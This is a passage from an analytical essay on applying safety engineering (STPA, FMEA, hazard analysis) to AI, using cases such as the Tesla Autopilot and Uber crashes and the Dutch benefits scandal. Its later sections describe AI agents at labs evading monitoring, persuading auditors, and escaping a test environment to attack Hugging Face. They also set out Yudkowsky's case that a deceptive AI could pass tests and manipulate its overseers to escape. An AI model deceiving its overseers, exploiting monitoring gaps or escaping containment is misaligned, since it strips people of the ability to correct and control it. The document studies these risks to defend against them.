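As with Mars Polar Lander, the parts of the car had worked as designed. The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed Autopilot to recognise crossing traffic. Tesla's first explanation, that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky, had suggested bad luck. The emergency brake responded only to vehicles ahead in the same lane, and no carmaker that the road safety regulator asked claimed that its own system did better. The regulator found no defect.

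The car lacked an enforced constraint. Tesla had written in the owner's manual that automatic steering was only for fully attentive drivers on roads entered and left by ramps. The road at Williston had ordinary junctions. The car had the map data to tell the difference, but Tesla still let drivers switch Autopilot on on such roads. The car checked attention only by measuring the force of the driver's hands on the wheel, which reveals little about where the driver is looking.

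Dobbe saw two possible remedies, better vision or restricted use. The NTSB recommended restricted use, along with a better way of sensing whether drivers are paying attention. By then Tesla had shortened the time before the first warning and made drivers who had needed three rounds of warnings wait up to an hour before using automatic steering again. Drivers could still turn it on wherever the lane markings were good enough.

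The board's finding of probable cause gives Dobbe less support than its recommendations do. The board named the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention, as the probable cause, and said Autopilot's design contributed to the inattention. But it addressed every recommendation to government agencies, manufacturers and their trade associations, and none to motorists.

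The NTSB also wanted manufacturers to report how many miles people drive with such systems switched on, because nobody can work out the systems' overall effect on safety without that figure. Dobbe's lesson on probability does not discuss using it to measure that overall effect. Investigators can explain one death by a missing constraint, but they need accident rates to tell whether Autopilot kills more people than it saves.

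Dobbe illustrates his lesson about operators with a different crash. In March 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The test driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at her phone, and most newspapers focused on her. Dobbe reports that federal investigators also named her conduct as the probable cause, but faulted Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its test drivers ineffectively and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages.

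He concludes that designers should expect such lapses and plan the task to allow for them. Operators need more than one way to reach a safe state, time to act in small steps, and a chance to notice and undo a mistake before it hurts anyone. He is therefore wary of laws that rely on human oversight, as the European Commission's draft AI rules of 2021 did. An official who rubber-stamps a machine's decisions may take the blame for them.

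### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. Many of the families ran up large debts and had to sell their homes or cars. Some couples divorced, and some people killed themselves. In 2020 the country's data protection agency concluded that officials had used a risk classification system in the affair. Dobbe adds that algorithms discriminated by ethnicity and income. He compares the case with the four conditions for control and finds that only one of them held:

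- *Action* was present. The system affected the world around it, because it informed officials' decisions.
- *Observability* was missing. The system worked from inputs that it had no legitimate reason to use.
- *Model* was missing. Nothing in the system represented what an accusation would do to a family.
- *Goal* was missing. Nobody had set a constraint that ruled out unjustified accusations.

Dobbe thinks an analyst who had included the families in the model would have arrived at such a constraint. In Dutch law, it would have meant giving families a proper way to contest a decision, which would also have given officials feedback. If a family that cannot defend itself pays, the records show recovered money, just as they would for real fraud, and officials have no way to learn that they are making mistakes.

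This short diagnosis was made after the event and does not establish that a hazard analysis would have prevented the scandal. The missing goal is the hardest condition to supply. Engineers can provide better data and a fuller model, but a constraint that protects families exists only if somebody with authority wants it, and officials under pressure to recover money may not. Dobbe admits that system safety methods can solidify existing power. He wants the people at risk to have a say, but he does not explain who would make a ministry give them one.

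In a related case, the Hague District Court ruled in 2020 that SyRI, a Dutch legal instrument for detecting benefit and tax fraud through statistical risk profiles, violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The court found that the legislation gave no information on which objective facts could justify treating somebody as a higher risk. The ruling fits Leveson's theory, because her control structure can include outside authorities above an organisation's managers. But the judges relied on human-rights law and did not need a hazard analysis.

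### Software, drift and blame

Software has few of the physical limits that steel and concrete impose on engineers, so people keep adding functions until nobody understands the whole program. Leveson calls this the *curse of flexibility*. She traced nearly all serious software accidents of the preceding twenty years to flawed requirements, which the programmers had implemented correctly. Outsourcing makes such flaws more likely because the programmers then know less about where the software will run.

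Dobbe calls large language models "unsafe by design" because they are extremely flexible and developers struggle to impose safety requirements on them. He has a similar worry about cloud computing, because a hospital that assembles its software from a cloud company's services cannot easily apply one safety requirement across all of it. He therefore wants the hazard analysis to include contracts and suppliers.

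The lesson on drift draws on Jens Rasmussen, a pioneer of system safety, who found that defences tend to decay in predictable ways when an organisation is mainly trying to save money. Dobbe recommends three ways of noticing this:

- *Audits* check whether the constraints still hold. They work less well if people change their behaviour for the auditor or if the auditor is not independent.
- *Investigations* of accidents and near misses should look beyond a root cause and lead to changes in the design.
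- *Reporting systems* can catch a problem before it becomes dangerous. People avoid them if the form is confusing, if nobody follows up, or if they fear that someone will use the report against them.

The OpenAI employees who warned about unmonitored tests did reach the top of the company, and by their account nobody followed up.

Dobbe considers the lesson on blame, which deals with fear of reporting, the most important. He takes his advice from Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot who wrote a book on just culture. An organisation should settle in advance how it will judge a risky act, keep that process separate from performance reviews, and allow appeals. It should also decide who takes part and who chooses them, so that managers do not simply appoint the judges. Dobbe adds the example of Boeing's 737 MAX because one company neglected safety in an industry known for taking it seriously.

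This advice suits a test driver who admits to looking at her phone, because her admission gives the company something to fix and punishing her would teach her colleagues to keep quiet. It suits a manager who overrules a warning less well, since the manager has reported nothing and the Dutch families could reasonably want to know who was responsible. Dobbe insists that system safety has improved individual accountability, but the steps he takes from Dekker concern how an organisation treats its own staff.

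### Where the system ends

Dobbe had developed his objection to technical safety research earlier, with Inioluwa Deborah Raji. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) looked for real cases of three problems from the 2016 list by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. (The paper is dated later than Dobbe's chapter, but the chapter cites it as work from 2020.) The 2016 list defines an accident as a case in which a designer had a certain objective in mind and the system produced harmful and unexpected results. It sorts accidents by where in the technical design process things went wrong.

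*Safe exploration* means that a system should do no harm while it is learning. Uber and Tesla improved their software with data from cars on public roads, so pedestrians and other drivers shared the risk of the experiment. As a safeguard, Uber's managers could review how test drivers had behaved, but they rarely did.

*Negative side effects* are harms that a system causes while pursuing its goal. Netflix's contest to improve its recommendations exposed subscribers' viewing records and led to a class action over privacy. The company stood to gain from the contest, while its subscribers bore the risk. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have backed down without the unusually strong legal protection for video records. They also count harms from building a model, such as those to badly paid workers who label disturbing material.

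*Scalable oversight* concerns tasks where it is too expensive to check the system's work often. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson. Privacy law prevented Watson from using patient records, so it relied on guidelines and journal articles, and no doctor became confident enough to use it on patients.

Raji and Dobbe concluded that safety researchers had drawn the system's boundary around what a developer controls, such as the reward function and training. The official explanations of these failures had more to do with managers, users and others outside that boundary. Raji and Dobbe asked researchers to test their theories against real cases, study errors in everyday engineering, and give affected communities a meaningful way to object.

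Raji and Dobbe get some details wrong. They wrote that investigators had declared Uber's safety culture to be the official cause of the Tempe crash, but Dobbe later wrote that the probable cause was the test driver's conduct and that the culture lay behind the contributing factors. They also use a cancer drug from 2018 to explain why the Watson project ended, though the article they cite for its ending is from 2017. Their larger point, that the fault can lie outside the model, holds despite these errors, but a few chosen cases cannot show how often it does. Technical work on the model also mattered in Tempe, because a car that had recognised the pedestrian might well have stopped for her.

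Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, made a similar argument about deliberate misuse. A phishing email may only tell somebody that a deadline is near and ask them to open an attachment. The malicious part is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a developer could stop the model from writing such emails only by making it refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be where attacks arrive, such as in email scanners. They also want red teams to warn society about what attackers will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to lead these teams, because a developer would rather not discover that its model is useful to hackers in ways it cannot prevent.

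They allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in its surroundings, and that blanket statements do not help people choose between the two.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the phishing email, but their argument depends on the harmful request looking like an innocent one. It is weaker where specific knowledge is dangerous in nearly every setting. If developers can keep that knowledge out of a model, they remove a hazard at its source, as Leveson prefers. The argument is also weaker for agents. Nobody had asked OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face, so the problem was not that the models lacked information about a malicious user's plans. Even then, the lack of monitoring was part of the cause, so a description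 of the models alone would not fully explain the attack.

### Whether AI safety should be a kind of engineering

The first full *International AI Safety Report*, by 96 experts, appeared in January 2025. Within about a week, Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, welcomed the report's mention of system safety but complained that it did little with the idea. The report's executive summary leaves out system safety. Its glossary defines a system as one or more models combined with components such as interfaces and content filters, but does not include the people who use it. The glossary defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs.

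Dobbe repeats his objection that this confuses safety with reliability, because a face-recognition program can work perfectly and still help somebody persecute a minority. He also objects to calling harm "unintended harm" when it comes from malfunctions that a developer could foresee, because the phrase shifts responsibility to users who could not foresee them.

Dobbe ends by calling safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. Engineers derive safety requirements from a particular use, such as choosing a drug dose, and nobody can list the requirements for a model meant for everything. For safety-critical work, he would usually prefer simpler models built for the purpose. That is good advice for a hospital, but calling safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron goes too far. Electric motors are general-purpose too, and engineers assess the safety of the lift or saw that contains one. Dobbe partly concedes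 this when he answers "In some ways, yes" to his own question of whether general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe.

Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have nearly the opposite worry. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), they argue that treating the field as a branch of safety engineering would shut out people who could help. They propose that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. Many researchers would accept this definition but in practice often treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal. As an example of a narrower definition, Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote the 2021 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, which put its "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks".

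Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the engineering definition is either uninformative or too narrow. If it means only that AI safety aims to prevent harm, the word "engineering" adds nothing. If it means that researchers must use engineers' methods, it excludes much work with the same aim. Their examples include philosophical arguments that intelligent agents would tend to seek power, estimates of the resulting risk, work on which values AI should follow, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them. If the narrow definition were adopted, they argue, funders would neglect this work and governments would not consult the people who do it.

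How much the definition excludes depends on what counts as engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe safety engineering as the study of engineered systems and their environments, and they accept that these can be sociotechnical systems. Later they name sociotechnical research among the things the definition would leave out. Dobbe quotes Leveson's broader account, in which system safety includes political processes, managers' attitudes, certification and public sentiment. Under Leveson's definition, a licensing scheme is an ordinary control that a regulator imposes on a developer, and estimating how likely AI is to seek power is a form of risk analysis.

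Even this broader definition excludes most research on which values AI should follow. Engineers can enforce a constraint once people agree on the losses they want to prevent, but Leveson's theory cannot determine whose losses count. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are therefore right that engineering should not be the test of who belongs to the field, but they overstate how many people that test would exclude. The broader definition is still narrower than theirs, because it requires somebody to name a hazard, state a constraint and work out who will enforce it, and many useful papers do none of this.

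It is also hard to find anyone who holds the strict view. Harding and Kirk-Giannini see it suggested in a 2023 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, but Weidinger and colleagues described their approach as "inspired by" system safety, which is a much weaker claim. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted their approach to stand alongside others, and Dobbe called for many disciplines to take part.

### Present harm and possible catastrophe

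Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject the worry that a field open to every harm would neglect catastrophes. They say it would support work on catastrophe whenever that work promised to prevent more harm than the alternatives, but would no longer give it automatic priority. They suspect that such work would not deserve more support than other work by this test.

The comparison is hard to make. Suppose a project lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, that saves 8,000 lives on average. If the reduction is actually one in a billion, it saves eight. Nobody can measure which figure is closer to the truth, and counting future generations would make both estimates far larger. A funding committee could rank the project first or last, and nobody could show that it was wrong.

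Researchers concerned with catastrophe also answer that it would be permanent. Some of the Dutch families suffered permanent losses too, but the country survived to investigate and change its practices. For the same reason, Hendrycks and Woodside could not accept Raji and Dobbe's preference for validating problems only through real cases. Smaller accidents may still give some warning, however, and since July 2026 both groups have had reason to examine a real case, the break-in at Hugging Face.

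Investigation is probably the most useful thing the two groups could share. After the Williston crash, the NTSB had to rely on Tesla's own software to read the car's data, and it recommended standard data that outsiders could retrieve. The people from METR and Redwood Research similarly depended on OpenAI for access. A legal right to see logs and interview staff would help people investigating false accusations of fraud as much as those investigating runaway agents. Both groups could also support a rule against operating systems outside the conditions their designers planned for. Under such a rule, Tesla would have had to restrict Autopilot, and a laboratory would have to keep a test model inside its test environment.

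Harding and Kirk-Giannini also point to shared technical causes. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. They want both kinds of research to appear at the same conferences and want companies to stop separating "ethics" teams from "safety" teams. Joint conferences would cost little. But a joint team has a single budget, and whoever divides it must again decide whether a project is worth eight lives or 8,000.

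The two groups would still disagree about general-purpose models. Dobbe proposes keeping them out of safety-critical settings, which works for harms that arise from an organisation's own use of a model. This would not have protected Hugging Face, which was not using the models that attacked it. A hospital that follows his advice protects its patients from a chatbot's bad diagnosis, but it remains exposed to an attack by a model that a laboratory elsewhere is testing.

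## Hazard analysis tried on machine-learning systems

Developers of machine-learning systems usually look for danger by measuring the model's accuracy, comparing its errors across groups of people, and trying inputs designed to make it fail. These tests can't reveal that two teams have misunderstood each other, or that nobody has the authority to switch the system off. Safety engineers look for such problems on paper, before anyone gets hurt, and since 2022 several groups have tried their procedures on AI. Most used STPA, which builds on Leveson's theory that accidents come from inadequate control.

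### STPA on a hospital ward

A clear worked example comes from Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*. Developers in the Netherlands were designing a program to warn doctors that a premature baby was likely to develop late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before the doctors suspected it themselves. The program uses linear regression, a simple statistical model, and a doctor decides what to do about each warning. STPA takes an analyst through four steps:

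1. *Name the losses and hazards.* A loss is an outcome that the people involved cannot accept, and a hazard is a state of the system that could lead to one. The losses here were death or injury of a baby, wasted time, damage to the doctor's reputation, and a breach of the patient's privacy. One hazard was that the doctor misdiagnoses the baby.
2. *Draw the control structure.* The analyst draws each controller above whatever it controls, with arrows down for control actions and arrows up for feedback. If the doctor may ignore the warning, it is feedback to the doctor. If the hospital requires doctors to follow it, the program is controlling the doctor, and the arrow points the other way.
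3. *Find the unsafe control actions.* The analyst checks each control action for the four kinds of unsafe control: an action that is wrong, missing, mistimed or of the wrong length. On the ward, a doctor might misuse the warning or order a blood test at the wrong moment.
4. *Write the loss scenarios.* The analyst asks why a controller would act unsafely. In one scenario, the doctor does not understand how to use the warning system.

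Each scenario then suggests a safety requirement. For this one, the hospital might have to train its doctors before it switches the program on.

Rismani and colleagues analysed the program's development in the same way. One unsafe control action was that the team preparing the data might choose clinical variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. A program trained on such variables could do very well on old records but be useless on the ward, because it would raise the alarm only after the doctor was worried.

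A careful data scientist might have found that mistake without STPA, since machine-learning researchers know it well and call it leakage. But a team that only tests the model has no particular reason to ask whether doctors must obey the warning. The answer affects how dangerous a false alarm is, and the team can't find it by measuring the program's accuracy.

The other two systems in the study were a program that sets insulin doses in an artificial pancreas without a person approving each one, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. Across all three systems, Rismani and colleagues listed 14 losses and drew nine control diagrams, but gave no total for hazards. They sorted the unsafe control actions into three kinds: malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and failures of communication. In a failure of communication, for example, a development team might receive the wrong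 safety requirements, or have too little time before the launch to meet the right ones.

They concluded that STPA's main concepts carry over to AI with few changes. They used their experience to write a guideline for people with no training in system safety, and four people tried out an early draft. The lead author carried out all three analyses, and the one for the sepsis program relied mostly on a published article and a preliminary meeting with a developer. Nobody analysed the same systems with another method, so the study shows that STPA can be used on AI but not that it finds more than the alternatives.

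### Starting from the parts

An older method, *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (FMEA), starts from the ways in which individual parts can fail. Engineers have used it since the 1940s, including on the space shuttle and American nuclear plants. They list what each part has to do, how it could fail to do it, what would happen then, what might cause the failure and how anyone would notice. They score three of these from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores:

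Risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The result lies between 1 and 1,000, and the team deals with the highest numbers first. Suppose a sensor feeding the sepsis program could fail in two ways. If it stops completely, the screen goes blank and a nurse notices, so the team might score the failure 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 2 for detection, which gives 54. If its readings slowly drift, nobody may notice for days. With the same severity and occurrence but 8 for detection, the drift gets 216 and goes to the top of the list. The detection score has to rise as a failure becomes harder to notice, or the product makes no sense. (Rismani and colleagues print this scale the other way round in their 2022 paper.)

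Multiplying the scores can hide how serious a failure is. A rare failure that kills (10 × 2 × 5) gets the same number, 100, as a constant nuisance (2 × 10 × 5). STPA avoids this problem by giving no scores, but that leaves the analyst without a ranking.

The bigger difference is in what each method leads a team to examine. FMEA makes the team ask how the sensor, the program or the alarm could break, while STPA also makes it ask what happens when all of them work and the doctor misreads a correct alarm. But engineers can also apply FMEA to the steps of a process, so a team that thought to list "the doctor reads the alarm" as a step could find the same problem.

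### What practitioners thought of the two methods

In 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Most were researchers, advisers or managers, only two were engineers, and none had expertise in safety engineering. The interviewers explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with the participants for about ten. They alternated which method came first.

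The practitioners mostly assessed risk by reading about similar technologies, brainstorming possible harms and running tests that engineers designed afresh for each project. They strongly agreed that both methods would bring useful structure to this work. They liked that STPA begins with the people affected and what they could lose, and several liked its list of four ways a control action can be unsafe. One research scientist had found it very difficult to get people in machine learning to write down a model of the entire system. If that is common, drawing the control structure could be worthwhile even without the rest of the analysis.

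They also expected their companies to resist. Companies reward product teams for launching products, and a risk assessment can delay a launch. At some companies the ethical review was optional, and the people who assessed a system could not always make anyone act on their findings. One product manager thought both methods were so far from the existing engineering culture that a company would have to hire "an entirely new type of person". STPA seemed harder to introduce than FMEA, because many practitioners already knew something like FMEA. They were interested in trying STPA only if they saw concrete evidence of its benefits.

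The practitioners did not see how to apply either method to a language model or image generator with no defined use or with many different uses. Rismani and colleagues added that neither method can determine whether a product is good for society. An analysis could slightly improve the safety of a program that classifies people by gender, but it would not address the objection that the task should not be automated at all.

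The practitioners approved of the methods after a quarter of an hour, so their approval was a first impression. It suggests that the methods are worth trying, but the practitioners had no chance to find out whether the methods would have caught anything new. Rismani and colleagues also cite a smaller study by Martelaro and colleagues, based on interviews with eight participants, which concluded that existing hazard analysis tools cannot readily support machine-learning systems.

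### OpenAI's analysis of Codex

At least one AI company, OpenAI, had already done its own hazard analysis. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI assessed Codex, a language model that writes computer code. The analysis resembled System Hazard Analysis, a traditional technique, rather than STPA. Heidy Khlaaf, one of the paper's two primary authors, objected four years later to calling OpenAI's models "rogue".

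Khlaaf and colleagues rated each hazard for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and for probability, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The combined rating determined what managers had to do. Standard definitions of severity did not cover everything a language model might do, so they added manipulation, discrimination and errors of judgement with serious consequences. They published three simplified examples.

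| Hazard | Rating before safeguards | Rating after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Codex helps somebody build a weapon or another safety-critical system | 1E: acceptable with management review | 3E: acceptable with management review |
| Codex writes code that is biased against some groups | 2B: unacceptable | 2C: undesirable, senior managers decide |
| Codex adds further bugs to code that already contains one | 2B: unacceptable | 2C: undesirable, senior managers decide |

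An ordinary test made up of clean, well-stated problems would miss the hazard involving bugs, because that hazard starts with a mistake by the programmer. Khlaaf and colleagues also identified a hazard they called "falling asleep at the wheel", in which programmers trust the model so much that they overlook details they would otherwise have noticed. The paper leaves out the full list of hazards for lack of space, so nobody outside OpenAI can count them or check what the company overlooked.

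The ratings were largely judgements, because Codex was too new for anyone to have good data on how often things went wrong. They also depended on what the model could do at the time. Khlaaf and colleagues rated the weapons hazard as improbable because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks. If a later model raised the probability from E to C, the rating would be 1C, which in their scheme requires the company to stop operations immediately. They therefore recommended testing the model's abilities throughout the product's life.

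### STPA at the leading laboratories

Two later studies applied STPA to AI agents that work inside the companies developing them. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) considered an agent that runs experiments on an AI company's confidential code when nobody knows whether it can be trusted. He listed six losses and 18 hazards, published four of the hazards as examples, and worked through four unsafe control actions.

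One of these is that the team responsible for the safeguards delays shutting the agent down after it tries to send confidential data out of the company. In Mylius's scenario, the company wants the research finished, the team believes closer monitoring will be enough, and the security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown. In another scenario, the agent persuades the human auditor to approve suspicious work.

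Mylius's scenario about the delayed shutdown, written a year before the break-in at Hugging Face, resembles the haste that OpenAI employees later described. But Hendrycks and Mazeika had already listed pressure from competitors among their diffuse factors in 2022, and it is easy to think of without STPA. The procedure did connect the pressure to a particular decision and a particular team, so a company can see whose authority it has to strengthen.

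Mylius's study came closer than the others to comparing STPA with another approach. Korbak and colleagues had already sketched a safety case for the same agent, and Mylius found causes of failure that the sketch would need to address. He acknowledges that they did not intend the sketch to be exhaustive. A reviewer using any method will usually find something to add to another team's sketch, and Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes.

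Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied an imaginary but typical AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They reconstructed the company's safeguards from public documents, mostly those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Their eight hazards include safeguards that do not match the model's actual abilities and an agent that works faster than its overseers can notice and stop it.

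The second hazard can arise even if every part of the system works. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring system reviewed the work of internal coding agents within about 30 minutes. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time. The safety team might then correctly order the agent to stop, but too late, because the warning arrived late or the company's approval procedure was slow.

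Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods, STECA and FRAM. STECA checks a written plan for missing controllers and feedback. They applied it to the published safety frameworks and related documents, and found that these name someone who can allow internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody with the authority to cut that use back. The companies may well have such a person and not say so. FRAM looks for harm that builds up from ordinary variation in how people work. For example, reviewers may read the agent's explanation of its code first, and then check whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging the code independently. A company may also introduce a new model overnight while its monitors are still set up for the old one.

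| Study | System | Losses | Hazards | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rismani and colleagues | Sepsis warning, insulin dosing, image generation | 14 | No total given | Three kinds, no total given |
| Mylius | Research agent at an AI company | 6 | 18 | Four worked through |
| Carlucci and colleagues | Coding agent at an AI company | 6 | 8 | 22 |

The counts are a poor measure of how thorough each study was. Mylius listed more than twice as many hazards as Carlucci and colleagues, though both studies looked at similar agents. This is partly because he described fairly specific events, such as the agent sending data to outsiders, while they described broad conditions. Carlucci and colleagues expect analysts working from the same documents to draw different diagrams and find different hazards, which they consider normal for such methods.

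Asking the same questions about every control action also produces some weak answers. For example, one of the 22 unsafe control actions is that the agent does not write code when an engineer asks it to. Carlucci and colleagues connect this to the hazard of safeguards that do not match the model's abilities, but it is hard to see how failing to write code would lead to that hazard.

Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to draft about 250 loss scenarios, checked them, and used another copy of the model to group them into 35 types. Mylius had suggested that STPA's small, well-defined steps would make it practical to use a language model this way. Doing so makes the analysis much less work, but it may also shape which scenarios people consider. Carlucci and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as a list of candidates. They did not rank the candidates because that would have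 required data from inside a company.

### Whether the lists make anyone safer

Carlucci and colleagues write that studying the model alone would not have produced their findings. That is true almost by definition, since testing a model does not show who may order a pause. A fairer comparison would set their method against an older one, or against experienced staff who think about the whole organisation without a special procedure. Carlucci and colleagues set aside FMEA and four other established methods because of how those methods work, without trying them on the same company.

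Experience in other industries is encouraging but inconclusive. Mylius describes a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of an online service. They found defects and estimated that doing the analysis at the start would have led the company to prevent at least four major incidents. But the estimate relies on hindsight, and one of the two people who reported the pilot co-wrote the STPA handbook. The pilot also dealt with reliability, which Leveson distinguishes from safety.

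Aviation, car and rail companies use STPA too, and in 2025 the engineering body SAE International published an STPA standard meant for all industries. This shows that many engineers find the method useful, but not that it reduces accidents. Even a fall in accidents would be hard to credit to one method, because Rismani and colleagues point out that when makers of medical devices and cars adopted safety engineering, their regulation and organisation changed as well.

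AI companies could produce better evidence themselves. Mylius proposes that a company without a structured method choose one danger, assign one or two people to analyse it with STPA, and compare the results and the cost with those of its current approach. A company could strengthen the test by having two teams analyse the same system separately, one with STPA and one in the usual way. If it sealed both lists of hazards and compared them with the next year's incidents and near misses, it would learn which team had foreseen more of these events and how many predicted hazards never appeared.

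Mylius found no sign in 2025 that the leading developers were using STPA or any other systematic method to identify hazards. Their safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts. These may work well, but outsiders cannot tell which hazards they leave out. Any omissions matter more now that OpenAI requires safety cases, because in a safety case the company can argue only that it has dealt with the hazards somebody has listed. Even a complete list helps only if people act on it, and OpenAI's executives reportedly did not act when employees warned them about unmonitored tests.

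### Drawing a system whose abilities nobody knows

All these methods need a description of what the system does, which is difficult to write for a machine-learning model. Kroll and Berzins (2022) explain the problem in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report for the US Navy on how to assess the safety of AI under the military's existing standard for system safety. Engineers normally verify software by comparing its behaviour with a specification, but a machine-learning system has no explicit specification, and its training data cover only a small part of what can happen in the world.

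Engineers usually know what a system can do when they begin analysing its hazards. Khlaaf and colleagues dealt with this difficulty by testing Codex first. They found, for example, that it handled two or three related variables in a program but did poorly with four or more. The tests gave them a basis for their ratings, but only for the abilities they had thought to test.

Rismani and colleagues could analyse how developers chose a model's data and design, because people control those choices. They found it much harder to draw a boundary around the model itself, since developers do not control what it learns and sometimes do not understand it. In practice, an analyst draws the model as a single box and concentrates on the people and programs around it.

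This works as long as the analyst knows which arrows lead out of the box. An analyst working from OpenAI's intended design would have had no reason to draw the internal service through which its agents reached the internet and one another. Public documents can also lead an analyst to draw an arrow that does not exist. OpenAI had reported that it monitored about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, so an outsider might have drawn a feedback arrow from every agent in the company, but OpenAI did not monitor the models under evaluation by default.

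One response is to write constraints that do not depend on a list of abilities. Carlucci and colleagues require the company to notice when a model has outgrown its safeguards, and then either to strengthen the safeguards or to restrict the model to what the safeguards can handle. Noticing this again requires good tests. Kroll and Berzins describe a related approach, in which engineers set limits on a system's behaviour and argue that anything it learns to do within them is safe. They warn that such arguments depend on assumptions that are hard to check and may stop being true. OpenAI's closed test environment was a limit of this kind, and the models being tested got out of it.

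## Whether safety engineering works when the hazard is an intelligent agent

Alignment researchers' strongest objection to treating AI safety as safety engineering is that a capable AI system with goals of its own might search for a case that its safeguards do not cover. The hazards in other industries do not plan. A nuclear reactor can surprise its operators, but it does not study the emergency pumps to find a way to disable them.

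Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the case in June 2022, the month Hendrycks and Mazeika published their guide. His list, *AGI Ruin*, gives reasons to expect that the first AI much more intelligent than people will kill everyone. He argued that such a system could have almost any goal, and that whatever the goal, the system would benefit from gaining resources, avoiding interference and appearing friendly until it was nearly certain to win.

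Yudkowsky was not answering Hendrycks and Woodside, but a reader of the third post of *Pragmatic AI Safety* put similar worries to them directly, in four objections:

- *Competition*: a developer that spends money on safety culture may lose to one that spends it on capability.
- *No second try*: system safety grew up around technologies that could not disempower humanity for ever.
- *Superhuman intelligence*: people developed the theory for systems of their own making, and it may not apply to something more intelligent than they are.
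- *Who controls whom*: in the theory, a better-qualified party controls a less qualified one, as a government controls companies. This would seem to put advanced AI in charge of people.

Competition makes costly safety measures harder to adopt, whether or not the hazard is intelligent. The objection about who controls whom rests on a misreading of the theory, because Leveson's controllers need not be superior to what they control. A nuclear regulator usually understands a plant less well than the engineers who run it, but can still do its job if it has a goal, a way to act, accurate reports and a good enough understanding of the plant. The objection about superhuman intelligence is much harder to answer, because an intelligent agent could falsify the reports and exploit the gaps in the regulator's understanding.

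### When the first failure is the last

Other industries became safer partly by investigating their accidents. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers can learn a good deal from weak systems, but that the first system capable of killing everyone must already be aligned when they run it, because otherwise nobody will be left to correct the mistake. He attributes most of the danger to the lack of a second attempt, and expects that people would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

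Yudkowsky would accept an AI that performed some very large and useful task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. On the scale of nines, a 50% chance is about 0.3 nines. He thinks a developer who got that far could probably bring the risk below 5%, or 1.3 nines, with slightly more effort. But he thinks developers are not on course to reach even the 50% threshold, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote about continually adding nines.

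Hendrycks and Woodside responded to the claim that there is only one chance. Although humanity either survives or does not, they wrote, the probability of extinction lies between zero and one, and safety measures can lower it. This is true, and Yudkowsky can accept it, but he doubts that the measures people currently know how to take would lower the probability by much.

Engineers have sometimes made things safe without first having an accident. The designers of nuclear weapons had no accidental nuclear detonation to learn from, so they relied on analysis, tests of the parts and near misses. Hazard analysis is also meant to find causes before anyone gets hurt. But luck may explain some of the safety record of nuclear weapons, and their designers understood how a warhead works far better than anyone understands what a neural network will do. Mars Polar Lander is a less comforting precedent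 because it crashed on its first real landing, although NASA could build another lander.

The 2022 texts accept that some failures would be irreversible. Hendrycks and Woodside held that failures are inevitable in a complex system but catastrophes are not, because people can stop a small failure from growing. A nuclear reactor's containment building does this with a physical barrier. The containment around an AI system usually includes people who read its output, and Yudkowsky believes that a much more intelligent system could escape by manipulating them. Stopping small failures from growing is therefore a reasonable plan for systems that people can still outthink, but a doubtful one for more intelligent systems.

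### Passing every test

Developers cannot train a system by letting it attempt a catastrophe and then correcting it, so they have to train it where its mistakes are harmless and rely on the lessons carrying over to situations where mistakes are dangerous. Yudkowsky points out that a system that behaves well in training may have acquired the goals its developers intended, or it may have other goals and behave well to mislead them.

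Whether tests can distinguish an honest model from a deceptive one depends on how well the deceptive model recognises tests. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a model is deceptive. An honest model would pass every test, while a deceptive one would fail any test it did not recognise. If a deceptive model recognises each test with 95% probability, independently of the others, it has only a 0.6% chance of passing a hundred tests. A perfect record would then reduce the developers' estimate of the chance of deception from 20% to about 0.15%.

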